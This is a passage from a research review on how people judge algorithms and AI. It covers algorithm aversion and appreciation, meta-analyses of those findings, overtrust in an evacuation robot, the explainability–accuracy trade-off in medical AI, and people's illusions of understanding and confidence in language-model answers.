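But Dietvorst's participants overestimated themselves too. Those who had seen no forecasts expected to get about 17 states exactly right, when people actually managed about 2. Those who had seen their own mistakes expected to get 8, about half as many. Estimates for the model were also about half as high, at 15, among people who had watched it. But while confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.75 among people who had seen nothing and 3.34 among those who had watched it, people's confidence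 in themselves hardly changed (2.92 and 2.78). Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human forecasts. Disappointment with the model's accuracy can therefore be only part of the explanation.

Nurses see a sepsis alarm's many false flags, but patients see almost none. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms more readily when they don't see the errors, so nurses might come to distrust an alarm that patients are happy with. But the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed came to trust their alarm partly by watching it work, possibly because they still made the decisions, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output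 even slightly.

### Taking advice before any mistake

People often have to judge a machine without having seen any of its results, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested how they respond to advice when they do. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read some advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some participants were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they thought it came from people.

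Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Participants were more reluctant to use a model when the alternative was their own judgement. When Logg's team reused Dietvorst's airline task and asked people to choose before seeing any forecasts, 88% chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Apparent distrust of machines may partly be attachment to one's own opinion, which also leads people to discount advice from other humans.

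Studies don't always separate aversion to algorithms from a general reluctance to take advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, counts any failure to follow correct advice from an algorithm as algorithm aversion, so a participant who ignored everybody's advice would also have counted. The rate was about 45% in both groups, significantly higher than the rate of following incorrect advice.

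Some experts seem to discount advice whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. In another of Logg's experiments, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to either. They were less accurate on three forecasts about business and world politics than lay people who had received the algorithm's advice, because the professionals had largely disregarded it. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may also be treating it much like a suggestion from a colleague.

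People who prefer a machine's advice can still give it too little weight. In a follow-up, some participants learned that an algorithm had combined the guesses of 314 people, while others received the guess of one person from the same pool. Because 314 combined guesses are much more reliable than a single guess, the first group should have adopted the algorithm's answer almost completely, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. The second group moved 24% of the way towards the one person's guess, when moving about half of the way would have been best.

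Logg's results are compatible with Dietvorst's, whose participants also tended to have more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster if they had seen neither perform. Seeing the model make mistakes can explain much of the difference between the two papers, but it can't explain why people refuse a machine they have never seen fail.

### Tasks that seem to need personal attention

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable at the task and the task doesn't require attention to the individual. They tested this with a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

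The studies involved 93 kinds of decision, such as diagnosing cancer. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable AI seemed at making each decision and how much the decision called for personal treatment. These ratings stand in for the participants' own beliefs, which may have differed.

For each result, Qin and colleagues calculated Cohen's *d*, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's responses vary. A positive *d* means that people preferred the AI. Where the coders thought AI was more capable and the task was impersonal, *d* was 0.27. Elsewhere it was −0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* has separate figures for each combination, after leaving out eight extreme results:

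| | Impersonal task | Personal task |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

In personal tasks, people don't seem to dislike capable AI any less than incapable AI, so capability may not always make AI more attractive. The researchers also sorted the decisions by whether they involved emotion or logical reasoning, but found no group in which people significantly preferred AI. Even for impersonal tasks at which AI seems more capable, the preference for AI is only a tendency. The researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study of such tasks runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a result of mild aversion would not be surprising.

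People may disagree about whether a task is personal. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter sees screening applications as routine, while the applicants see it as very personal. A hospital manager might think of a sepsis alarm as software that searches records, while a patient thinks of it as a diagnosis. An AI guard that screens another model's output seems closer to fraud detection, which MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists among the tasks for which people tend to favour AI. If Qin's account is right, the public should accept a machine in that role fairly easily, provided people believe it catches more than human reviewers would. This is an extrapolation, because the newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

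Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, for attitudes than for behaviour, and in studies where each participant judged only the AI or only the human. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, perhaps because people there worry less about losing their jobs to AI. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The countries and studies differ in many other ways, so none of these factors is necessarily a cause.

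### How strong the reluctance is

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. The average *d* was −0.21, so people responded somewhat less favourably to AI than to humans.

To see what this means, suppose that ratings of the AI and of the human follow bell curves with the same spread. Pick one person at random who rated the AI and one who rated the human. The probability that the AI received the higher rating is

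Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent ratings varies more than a single rating does. For *d* = −0.21, the probability is Φ(−0.15), or about 44%. It would be 50% if people had no preference. On the same assumptions, Qin's figures of 0.27 and −0.50 correspond to about 58% and 36%.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an even smaller reluctance. Their meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people gave an average *d* of −0.15, which corresponds to 46%. The meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so they don't confirm each other independently. The individual results in Li's analysis also varied widely, from −2.04 to 1.53, and more than a quarter favoured AI. The averages therefore depend on which tasks researchers chose to study. *In Praise of Computation*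 reports that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many changed their minds in its favour, but many others did not.

The reluctance also seems to be shrinking. In Li's data, *d* rose by about 0.02 a year after adjustment for other differences between studies. At that rate, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years, though there is no particular reason to expect a steady pace. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgements of competence. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, dates much of the decline to the period since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If Qin's account is right, though, people who now think AI is competent may still refuse it for personal tasks.

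The features of a particular safety role matter more than the average response to AI. Li and colleagues found that the effect size (*d*) was about 0.34 lower for AI that carries out a task itself than for AI that only gives advice. This suggests that people will resist a driverless car more than a sepsis alarm. Zehnle and colleagues also found particularly negative responses to AI in transport and public safety. People tend to set a stricter safety standard for driverless cars than for human drivers.

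Danger itself may not be the reason. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026), a meta-analysis of 1,191 effect sizes, found that functional risk (roughly, the risk that something won't work) and psychological risk mostly made people's perceptions of automated agents less negative compared with humans. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks that affect only the user and those that also affect others. These findings don't directly contradict Zehnle's, because perceiving a machine as competent is different from wanting to use it. Driving and policing also differ from office work in ways other than danger. For example, the machine may have to act on its own or make a moral judgement.

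The meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for software. The difference may come from the tasks in the studies. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives service robots in restaurants as an example of AI that people appreciate, and a restaurant robot that brings the wrong order does little harm. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how people will react to a robot in a hospital.

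### What people think machines lack

Qin's account implies that people think a machine can't properly take account of an individual. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, told MIT that people want a doctor "who can see them as distinct from other people". *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites earlier work in which Longoni and colleagues reduced aversion by describing an algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics. This suggests that the belief that machines can't do so is one cause of aversion.

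Dietvorst's participants held a version of this belief that applied only to people. In four of the studies, they compared the model with a human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). The averages for treating each student individually were 3.60 and 3.48, which favoured the human. The averages for treating each state individually were 2.94 and 2.89, which is close to even. Participants apparently thought that a formula misses something about people, not that it treats everything alike.

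For a sepsis alarm, the belief is partly right, because the software can't use information that nobody has entered in the patient's record, however many items it reads.

People also doubt that machines have a moral sense. Li and colleagues connect this to the belief that machines lack emotion and empathy, which fits the low ratings that people gave ChatGPT for feeling. They also cite Dietvorst and Bartels, who found that people object to AI making moral trade-offs because they expect it to consider only the consequences. Someone might worry, for example, that a hospital system would take a ventilator away from one patient to save two others. In Li's data, *d* was 0.20 lower for tasks with a moral element. Moral tasks differ from others in many ways, so this difference alone can't establish the cause, but Dietvorst and Bartels's work provides more direct evidence.

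Seeming to have feelings may not make a machine more acceptable. Participants in Colombatto's quiz who saw more emotion in ChatGPT took somewhat less of its advice. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI that looked or talked like a human, with a difference in *d* of 0.38.

People may forgive machines less partly because they believe machines can't learn from their mistakes. If a machine will keep repeating an error and a person won't, it makes sense to give the person another chance. Dietvorst's participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.67 and 3.91, and at improving with practice. But the researchers collected these ratings only for exploration. They suggested convincing people that models can learn, but didn't test whether this would change anyone's choice. Their evidence that the belief is a cause is therefore weaker than Longoni's evidence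 about individual characteristics.

The belief also overstated how much people would learn in Dietvorst's task. In one study, all 206 participants made 15 practice forecasts with feedback. Their average error was 29.1 percentile points during practice and 28.6 in the ten forecasts that followed, so they had learned almost nothing. The model hadn't learned either, since it was a fixed formula. But when a real safety system fails, developers can investigate, correct the software and send the correction to every hospital that uses it, whereas what a doctor learns from a mistake usually helps only that doctor's patients.

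### Following a robot through smoke

People can also follow a machine when they have good reason to doubt it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people to follow a robot to a meeting room. For half, the robot performed badly on the way. While each participant was in the room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then directed the participant towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it. In a small additional trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come.

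The result surprised the researchers, because people in earlier computer simulations had stopped trusting a robot after it made a mistake. It also looks like the reverse of Dietvorst's finding, but Dietvorst's participants had seen ten or more forecasts and had time to consider an alternative they liked, their own judgement. People in the smoke had to decide quickly, while a machine that seemed to be there for emergencies directed them. They may also have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting and still know the fire exits.

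The experiment was small, and only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly. Even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow such a robot, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 would refuse. The experiment also had no human guide for comparison, so we can't tell whether people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a stranger in a high-visibility vest. Some may have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that seeing a machine fail will reliably keep people from relying on it too much.

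It also gives us reason to be careful with surveys of attitudes. A person who says they would never follow a robot after watching it get lost may be sincere, but they are answering in a quiet room with time to think. The earlier simulations had a similar weakness and gave the wrong impression of what people would do in a smoke-filled hallway.

In the meta-analyses, people tend to favour machines less in their behaviour than in their stated attitudes, so we can't correct surveys by assuming that people always rely on machines more than they say. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues found that *d* was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes after adjusting for other differences, although a simple comparison showed no significant gap. The direction of the gap probably depends on the situation, including how much time people have and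 whether they can see an alternative.

Only 7 of Li's 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings, and the rest came from hypothetical ones. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects became smaller as studies became more realistic, so some of the measured aversion may come from asking people to imagine a machine they have never used. A survey could therefore mislead the designers of a safety system about whether people will trust it too little or too much. If people say they distrust an evacuation robot, its designers may try to make it more persuasive, when the greater danger is that people will follow it into a dark room. A hospital that wants to know whether tired staff would act on a faulty alert would learn more from a drill with some deliberately wrong alerts than from a questionnaire.

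## Explanation or accuracy: what people choose

Researchers can also get misleading survey results if they ask people whether they want something but not what they would give up for it. Most people say that a machine making serious decisions should be explainable, and the nurses wanted reasons with their sepsis alerts. But some of the most accurate AI systems are hard to explain, so a hospital may have to choose between a system its staff can follow and one that makes fewer mistakes. When researchers offer people this choice, the answers depend a great deal on the systems offered.

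### Rating explainability on its own

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 Americans rated 20 uses of AI from 1 to 5 on how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one had no significant effect. In two more surveys, with samples matched to the US and UK populations, the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and were also higher when the AI allocated something scarce.

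Parole and photo albums differ in many ways besides their stakes, so the researchers varied stakes and scarcity separately. They gave 84 people four versions of each of five scenarios, such as an AI that decides who gets a vaccine. High stakes raised the importance people placed on explainability by 0.85 points on the same scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

The ratings also changed little with the AI's accuracy. Another 261 Americans rated how important explainability was for AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated it slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average never fell below 3.72. The researchers stopped at 90% because few models at the time were more accurate. Many models now are, but the cleared sepsis alarm is not.

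### When explanation costs accuracy

In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The midpoint was 0, and negative scores favored accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 among 1,344 people matched to the US population. Both averages are clearly below zero, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many participants probably favored explainability.

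High stakes and scarcity, which had made people rate explainability as more important, now moved them slightly further towards accuracy. The effect of stakes was *d* = 0.12 in the smaller study, where each person saw all four versions of a scenario, and 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) in the larger one, where each person saw only one version. The effect of scarcity in the larger study was 0.03. Nussberger and colleagues call these effects extremely small. The published *d* of 0.06 may be too low, because the regression coefficient for stakes in that study was −0.28. That is about 0.2 of the standard deviation implied by the paper's own test statistics, which would still be a small effect.

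People can want explanations more when the stakes are high and also give them up more readily, without contradicting themselves, because the two tasks measure different things. Suppose someone assigns a value *a* to accuracy and a value *e* to explainability. The importance rating reflects *e* alone, while the slider reflects the difference *a* − *e*. If higher stakes raise *e* from 1 to 2 and *a* from 2 to 4, this person will rate explainability as more important than before and also lean further towards accuracy. People can call every good quality a machine might have important, but a trade-off forces them to decide whether they would accept more wrong decisions in exchange for explanations.

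The slider is a crude measure of what people prefer. One end represents an AI that is never accurate, which would be useless for allocating vaccines however well someone could explain it, so hardly anyone should choose that end. The slider also doesn't specify how many more mistakes people must accept for a given amount of explanation. Someone who would happily give up two points of accuracy for a full explanation, but not twenty, can't express that on the slider.

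Nussberger and colleagues also point out that their wording may have made accuracy more attractive. They told participants that "the more accurate an AI, the fewer mistakes it makes", but their definition of explainability mentioned no comparable harm. People may mean more by accuracy than a low error rate. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 US adults about trade-offs in automated decisions about issues such as mortgages and prison sentences, and found that participants regarded unfair or manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy. People who think this way may choose accuracy believing that it includes fairness.

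The studies also measured attitudes, not behaviour, and the researchers collected the data between 2019 and 2021.

### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, one of 18 people in Manchester and one of 18 in Coventry. In February 2019, the jurors spent five days considering whether AI should explain its decisions even if this makes them less accurate, and they had definite figures to choose between. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the population of England, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions, and paid each of them £500.

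On the first two days, the jurors questioned four expert witnesses, one of whom argued for accuracy and another for explanations. They then considered four scenarios, choosing from the same three systems each time, according to *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, system B was 85% accurate and gave a partial one, and system C was 95% accurate and gave none. The jurors learned that A was less accurate than human experts, B about as accurate and C more accurate. They discussed the systems in small groups and then voted anonymously.

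| Scenario | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial explanation | C: 95%, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. The apparent preference for a compromise in recruitment therefore comes mostly from one group of 18 people.

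In the healthcare scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They reasoned that a stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly and can hear the reasons later. They also doubted that patients could do much with an explanation, since patients can't change most of the facts behind a diagnosis or a match. Jurors in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

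Jurors saw more use for explanations in the other two scenarios, recruitment and criminal justice. With an explanation, a rejected applicant could improve the next application or challenge the decision. Jurors also thought a job did not necessarily have one best candidate, which makes an error harder to define. In the criminal justice scenario, some doubted that an AI could predict reoffending at all, and many worried about bias in the data. An explanation might expose that bias and give an offender something to work on.

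Jurors seem to have valued an explanation according to what the person receiving it could do with it. They were mostly considering the patient, though, and hospital staff may be able to do more with one. A stroke patient can't do much with a list of contributing measurements, but a nurse who knows about a patient's dialysis catheter might spot that the system has missed something. When the ICO discussed the results with people from industry, some also thought explanations might matter more to healthcare professionals than to patients. The votes are therefore weak evidence that hospitals can do without explanations for staff.

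Only one juror thought an AI should explain its decisions in contexts where a human normally wouldn't, and none thought explanations were necessary in every context.

Only 10 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for a stroke patient to receive an explanation, and 13 for a kidney patient, compared with 24 for a job applicant and 26 for an offender. This conflicts with Nussberger's surveys, which would lead us to expect especially high ratings in the medical cases, because stroke and kidney failure are so serious and donor kidneys are scarce. Perhaps five days of discussing the trade-off between explanation and accuracy had lowered the ratings. Even so, at least ten of the 13 jurors who thought an explanation important for kidney patients must have voted for the system that gave none, because only three jurors voted for anything else.

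The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a Stroke Association support worker. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scenarios harder to compare.

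### A Danish choice experiment

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite of what the juries decided about medicine. In their choice experiment, 1,027 Danish adults imagined that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. Each person made twelve choices, each time picking one of three systems or rejecting them all. The systems differed in six attributes, which the researchers had selected using two focus groups and earlier literature.

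| Attribute | Levels, from least to most preferred | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | AI system; physician | 46.8% |
| Explanation | none; less than a physician's; equal to a physician's | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | not tested for bias; tested | 14.8% |
| Performance | as good as a physician; somewhat better; significantly better | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | treatment planning; diagnosis | 3.0% |
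| Severity of disease | less severe and very severe; less severe only | 1.5% |

Explanation had about four times the weight of performance, and only the wish for a physician to take final responsibility counted for more. But these weights depend on the levels that the researchers offered. The analysis assigns each level a value, and an attribute's weight is roughly

(value of its best level − value of its worst level) / (sum of these differences over all six attributes).

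The lowest performance level respondents could choose was "equally good as physician's", because Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce a worse system. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have increased the weight respondents gave to performance. People have less reason to choose on performance when every system is at least as good as a physician.

The published values for each level of explanation and performance allow a closer comparison with the juries. An explanation equal to a physician's has a value of 1.106, a lesser explanation −0.270 and no explanation −0.836. Performance equal to a physician's has a value of −0.319, and significantly better performance 0.267. The jury's system B resembles a system that performs as well as a physician and gives a lesser explanation, for a total of −0.270 − 0.319 = −0.589. System C resembles one that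 performs significantly better and gives no explanation, for a total of −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569. A Dane with average preferences would therefore have almost no preference between them.

This person would clearly prefer a system that performs and explains itself as well as a physician to one that performs better but gives no explanation. By the usual formula for choice experiments, the probability of choosing the first system is about 80%. The jurors never had that option, because the only system that gave them a full explanation was less accurate than a human expert. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the options people were given.

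Some of the difference between the jurors and the Danish sample remains, because the jurors clearly preferred C to B, by 31 votes to 5 for stroke and 33 to 2 for kidneys. They had seen percentages, while the Danes read only that a system was "significantly better", which may suggest a smaller benefit than ten more correct diagnoses in every hundred. The jurors had also spent days hearing about stroke and transplants. It is hard to say which group's answers are the better guide to policy. The jurors knew more, but the Danish sample was much larger and closer to what the public thinks without that preparation.

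### Newer studies and other countries

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the Danish experiment with 596 people in Singapore in 2023. Explainability had a weight of 27.7%, almost the same as in Denmark, and the quality of the AI's suggestions had a weight of about 9%. Responsibility was less dominant than in Denmark, at 31.5%. The pattern therefore isn't limited to Denmark, but the experiment didn't test how people would treat a worse machine, because the lowest quality was again "as good as a doctor's". Two of the Danish researchers were also on the Singapore team.

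Explainability had a smaller advantage over diagnostic accuracy in a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, which *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites. Dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among those who had used AI before, at 29.5% to 16.0%, so familiarity with AI may not reduce the wish for explanations.

The broadest evidence comes from *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries. The patients were generally positive about AI but preferred explainable systems and physician-led decisions. Hospitals recruited whoever was available, so the survey is better evidence that these preferences are widespread than of how common they are in any one country.

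Only 9 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate recruitment system, but job seekers in a newer experiment gave more weight to a 20-point improvement in accuracy than to an explanation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between hiring systems. Adding a meaningful explanation raised the probability that someone chose a system by 12.8 percentage points. Reducing the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points.

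A possible reason is that the hiring systems could also offer other protections, such as a human review after a rejection. Jurors wanted explanations partly so that applicants could challenge a decision, and their scenario offered no other way to do so. Applicants who can demand a review need an explanation less. Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued explanations about equally whether the system made few errors or many, which is close to what Nussberger's team found when they varied accuracy. If people wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should want them much more from a machine that makes many.

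The jurors and the Danes were not judging language models, and there is less evidence about how people judge those. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) comes closest. It analyzes PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the answers. People's stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but on average had almost no relation to the text features the researchers chose to represent those qualities. If the same is true of explanations, someone who says that explanations matter may reward an answer that seems well explained, whether or not it contains much explanation. This is speculative, since the analysis did not test how people choose between explanation and accuracy.

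### Should medicine put accuracy first?

Philosophers disagree about whether hospitals should put explanation or accuracy first. Alex John London argues for accuracy, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out his case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before arguing against it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients accept such drugs because they work. If a less accurate AI means more wrong diagnoses, choosing it will lead to more deaths unless it brings some compensating benefit. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models in general without evidence of such a benefit.

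Hatherley and colleagues reply that an AI helps patients only through what doctors do with it. If doctors distrust a system they can't understand, they may ignore it, and its accuracy is then wasted. How much this matters depends on how often they ignore it. Let *h* be the share of cases that doctors get right alone, *m* the share that the machine gets right, and *f* the share in which doctors follow the machine. If they are no more likely to follow it when it is right, the share of cases they get right with its help is

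*h* + *f*(*m* − *h*).

Suppose that doctors alone are right in 75% of cases, an unexplainable system in 95% and an explainable one in 85%. In the cases where doctors follow it, the unexplainable system raises accuracy by 20 percentage points and the explainable one by 10, so the explainable one does more good only if doctors follow it more than twice as often. That could happen, but clinicians at Duke and at the hospital using the earlier Bayesian Health system relied on alarms that they did not understand. A silent trial and some local results can overcome doctors' reluctance to use an unexplainable system, so that reluctance seems a poor reason to give up ten correct diagnoses in every hundred.

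The calculation would change if explanations helped doctors notice the machine's errors, because doctors could then follow it mainly when it was right. Much of the dispute depends on the empirical question of whether explanations do this.

Hatherley and colleagues make a stronger point, that a system can diagnose more accurately in testing without making patients any healthier. This can happen if staff misread its output or the diagnosis doesn't change the treatment. The comparison with aspirin is weaker as a result, because doctors accept a drug they can't explain when trials have shown that patients do better on it, and a good accuracy score doesn't show that. So London's argument seems to justify using an unexplainable system only if someone has measured a benefit to patients.

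Not knowing how something works also creates problems that may appear only later. Nussberger and colleagues use legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people obtain without understanding them. If nobody knows how a drug works, it is hard to predict which other drugs will make it dangerous. Similarly, if a hospital used one AI to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets a scarce treatment, staff who understood neither would struggle to foresee how errors in one would affect the other.

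Hatherley and colleagues reject a blanket preference for accuracy, but they don't reject the use of unexplainable systems. London objects to a blanket preference for simpler models. These positions are closer than the talk of lethal prejudice suggests. Their main disagreement is over which system's supporters must produce evidence when a hospital has to choose between an explainable system and a more accurate one.

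### When there is no trade-off

The hospital may not have to choose between explanation and accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, calls the trade-off a myth. She argues that when data are organised into fields with a clear meaning, as medical records often are, simple models can perform about as well as complex ones. Developers who understand a model can also find and correct errors in its data, so explainability sometimes improves accuracy. Rudin and Joanna Radin suggest that developers often use unexplainable models because they have never tried to build explainable ones.

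The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the trade-off between explanation and accuracy artificial, but it wanted to learn how much explanations mattered to jurors. Making people choose is a reasonable way to find that out. But a vote for system C doesn't justify selling an unexplained system where an equally accurate explainable one exists, because no juror had a reason to vote against a system that was 95% accurate and fully explained.

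The trade-off can also be an excuse. Senior managers and data officers at one of the ICO's discussions thought that some organisations blamed technical limits when the real obstacles were cost and resources. Nussberger and colleagues mention a formula for allocating Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of rules written by hand.

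Rudin's objection applies more to some safety roles than others. A sepsis alarm uses the kind of data Rudin has in mind, so a hospital can reasonably ask whether the developer compared the product with a simple model on the same patients. An AI guard has to judge free text, where simple rules are not enough, so the trade-off is more likely to be real. Rudin and Radin cite image-recognition systems that became more explainable without losing much accuracy, but this doesn't show that developers could do the same for a guard.

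## What explanations do to understanding and trust

The dispute over explainable medical AI depends partly on whether explanations help doctors notice a machine's mistakes. An explanation may make people feel that they understand the machine, and trust it more, without making them any better at telling when it is wrong.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their research, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as can openers and zips. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and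 rated their understanding again. Ratings were lower after people tried to explain. Later researchers estimated the fall at *d* = 0.49, about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same illusion in three studies with 607 people.

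This may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A nurse who has answered a sepsis alarm for a year may feel she understands it because she knows what to do when it goes off.

In the experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest in general, whereas the usual account is that it shows them the gaps in their knowledge of the thing they are explaining.

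Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to skin cancer in five experiments with 2,699 people. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes the design. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin, and rated how well they understood the process. They then wrote out the process as best they could and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 out of 7 for the dermatologist, but did not change significantly for the algorithm (3.99 to 3.83).

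Before they tried to explain, people felt that they understood the doctor better than the algorithm by 1.09 points, and afterward the difference was 0.69. On these figures, the illusion of understanding accounts for a little over a third of the original difference. The rest may be illusion that explaining did not remove, or people may really know more about how doctors look at moles.

Cadario and colleagues found that feeling less able to understand the algorithm made people more reluctant to use it, and that a brief explanation helped. Some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or algorithm identifies cancerous moles. In one experiment, average willingness to use the algorithm was 4.61 out of 7 without the diagram and 5.31 with it, almost the same as for the doctor (5.32). In another, the diagram roughly halved the doctor's advantage over the algorithm.

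The researchers also ran two online advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times in total. One stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Of the people who saw the longer version, 6.36% clicked, compared with 3.29% for the shorter one. A click is a small commitment, but the extra words nearly doubled the rate without giving any information about how often the app misses a cancer.

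People can also develop an illusion of understanding about the machine itself. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people overrated their understanding of an AI system after reading explanations of its individual outputs. They lowered their ratings after taking a test on the system.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

A language model calculates a probability for each answer it might give, and researchers use the probability of the chosen answer to measure the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studies the calibration gap, which is people's confidence in a model's answer minus the model's own confidence. In the paper's illustration, a model assigns a probability of 46% to its answer, which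 is wrong, but a person who reads the model's explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 95%, a gap of 49 percentage points.

To compare the two kinds of confidence over many answers, the researchers measured how far each was from the model's actual accuracy. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the sum over all groups of

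(group's share of the answers) × |average confidence − proportion correct|.

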